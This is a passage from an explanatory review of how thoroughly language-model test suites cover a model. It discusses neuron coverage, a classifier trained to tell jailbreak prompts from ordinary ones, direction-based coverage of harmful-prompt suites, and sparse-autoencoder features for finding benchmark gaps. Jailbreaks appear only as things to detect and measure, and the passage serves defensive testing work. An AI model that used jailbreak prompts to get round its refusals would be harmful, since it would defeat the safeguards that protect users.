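Using all three measures raised the yield from 15.89% to 20.45%, a gain of 4.56 percentage points, or 29% more adversarial examples. The paper's abstract gives this gain as 4.56%, but the introduction gives 3.35%, which matches no row of the results. Neuron coverage alone added only 0.15 points.

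The comparison probably overstates the value of coverage, as the TensorFuzz comparison may have. The unguided method apparently mutated only the original texts, while the guided one could mutate already changed texts again. Using three measures gave a text three ways to qualify for further mutation, so more changes could accumulate. Repeated synonym swaps can also alter a text's meaning, so the correct answer may have changed for some of the 456 extra examples.

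Ren and colleagues conclude that coverage helps to assess simple diversity but is largely ineffective at revealing errors. This fits how the measures work, since varied texts tend to produce varied neuron activations whether the model's answers are right or wrong.

### Ordinary and jailbreak prompts

The 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues seems more encouraging. They found that models had different activation patterns for ordinary prompts and *jailbreak* prompts, which people write to get harmful content that a model would normally refuse to produce. They trained a small classifier on the number of active neurons in each attention layer for labelled prompts of both kinds. Its accuracy averaged 93.61% across three models.

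That could make the classifier useful as one part of a filter, but false alarms would be a problem. On Llama 2, it wrongly flagged 4.4% of ordinary prompts from the same source as its training examples and 8.6% of those from a different source. If 10 of 10,000 prompts are jailbreaks, even the lower rate would produce about 440 false alarms for at most 10 correct ones.

Telling two known groups apart is also a different task from measuring how thorough a test suite is. The classifier was trained on labelled examples and classifies one prompt at a time, whereas a coverage measure has to score a whole suite and indicate what is missing, including kinds of failure that nobody has labelled yet. If a suite consisted of 1,000 near-copies of one jailbreak prompt, the classifier might detect every one, but the suite would test the model against only one kind of attack.

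Zhou and colleagues also measured the coverage of whole test suites. When they added 500 jailbreak prompts to 1,500 ordinary ones, neuron coverage in Llama 2's attention layers rose by 18.9%, compared with 3.2% when they added 500 paraphrases of prompts already in the suite. They did not try adding 500 new ordinary prompts, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from novelty alone.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, started instead with suites of harmful prompts. Adding harmless prompts raised the average of five neuron-level measures by 21.6% on one collection and 43.3% on another. Adding the same number of successful jailbreak prompts raised it by only 9.6% and 12.9%. Together, the two studies suggest that these measures respond to whichever prompts are least like the rest of the suite, which were the jailbreak prompts in the other study and the harmless ones in this one.

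### Counting learned features

As a remedy, Wei and colleagues counted directions instead of neurons. A direction is a weighted combination of many neurons' activations. They ran 100 harmful prompts through each model, found the 64 directions along which the activations varied most, and applied versions of the older coverage measures to those directions. On these measures, harmless prompts raised average coverage by only 0.8% and 2.7%, while successful jailbreak prompts raised it by 7.7% and 17.9%. Coverage was also 52% higher for a suite with ten categories of harm than for one of the same size with two, whereas the neuron-level average was only 1% higher.

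The measure depends heavily on the 100 prompts that define the directions. When a suite's categories of harm were absent from those prompts, coverage was 25% lower than when they were present. Wei and colleagues consider this a strength, because it shows that coverage tracks the chosen concepts. But tests for a kind of harm nobody thought to include may add little coverage, even though that is the kind a tester would most want to know about.

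Sparse autoencoders, the auxiliary networks that learn features from a model's activations, offer a broader list. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, used them to look for gaps in benchmarks, the standard test sets for language models. For each question, they average a feature's activation over the tokens, so that long questions don't count for more. They then calculate

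coverage of a feature = its total activation over the benchmark / the average total for all features

If three features have totals of 6, 3 and 0, the average is 3, so their coverage is 2, 1 and 0. These values are multiples of the average, whereas neuron coverage is a percentage. They show which features a benchmark tests heavily and which it tests little or not at all.

Bohacek and colleagues found that 314 of Llama 3.1 8B's features, about 1%, were entirely missing from ten benchmarks. Each feature has a short description written by a program, so a tester learns more than they would from the number of an inactive neuron. The missing features included the assistant explaining its limitations and why it needs more information, and a tester can write questions about those.

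The method identified compilers and computer security as underrepresented in SWE-Bench, a test of programming ability. This is easy to check, since none of the benchmark's twelve software projects is a compiler or a security tool.

A benchmark doesn't need to cover every feature. A second language model classified between 4.9% and 34.5% of the Llama features as relevant, depending on the benchmark. The method also can't detect a concept that the autoencoder has not learned. A low score on a feature may only mean that the feature appears in hard questions.

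*Less is Enough* (2026) applies a similar idea to generated text, counting a feature as covered if the text activates it. It contrasts this with clustering similar texts, where one text can make every feature associated with a cluster look covered. For example, a cake recipe might cover a "cooking" cluster without mentioning food allergies.

### Counting topics and tasks

Testers without access to a model's weights can count topics instead. They list the subjects or tasks that the model should handle, set a minimum number of tests for each, and report the share of the list that meets the minimum. If the minimum is ten questions and 40 of 50 topics have at least that many, coverage is 80%. Unlike NLC, this measure is monotonic, independent of order and bounded. CheckList's list of abilities is an earlier version of this approach.

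Sorting results by topic can also reveal weaknesses that are not visible in an average. Bohacek and colleagues cite a mathematics benchmark on which the overall score was 54%, but scores on individual topics ranged from 27% to 74%.

But someone has to write the list, and broad headings can hide gaps. Ten easy questions about contracts would cover "contract law" as fully as ten hard ones. Learned features may help even when the model under test is closed. Bohacek and colleagues analysed Llama's results with features from Gemma 2 2B and found similar themes, though individual features did not match exactly. A tester could therefore use an open model to look for subjects missing from a benchmark, then test a closed model with new questions on those subjects.
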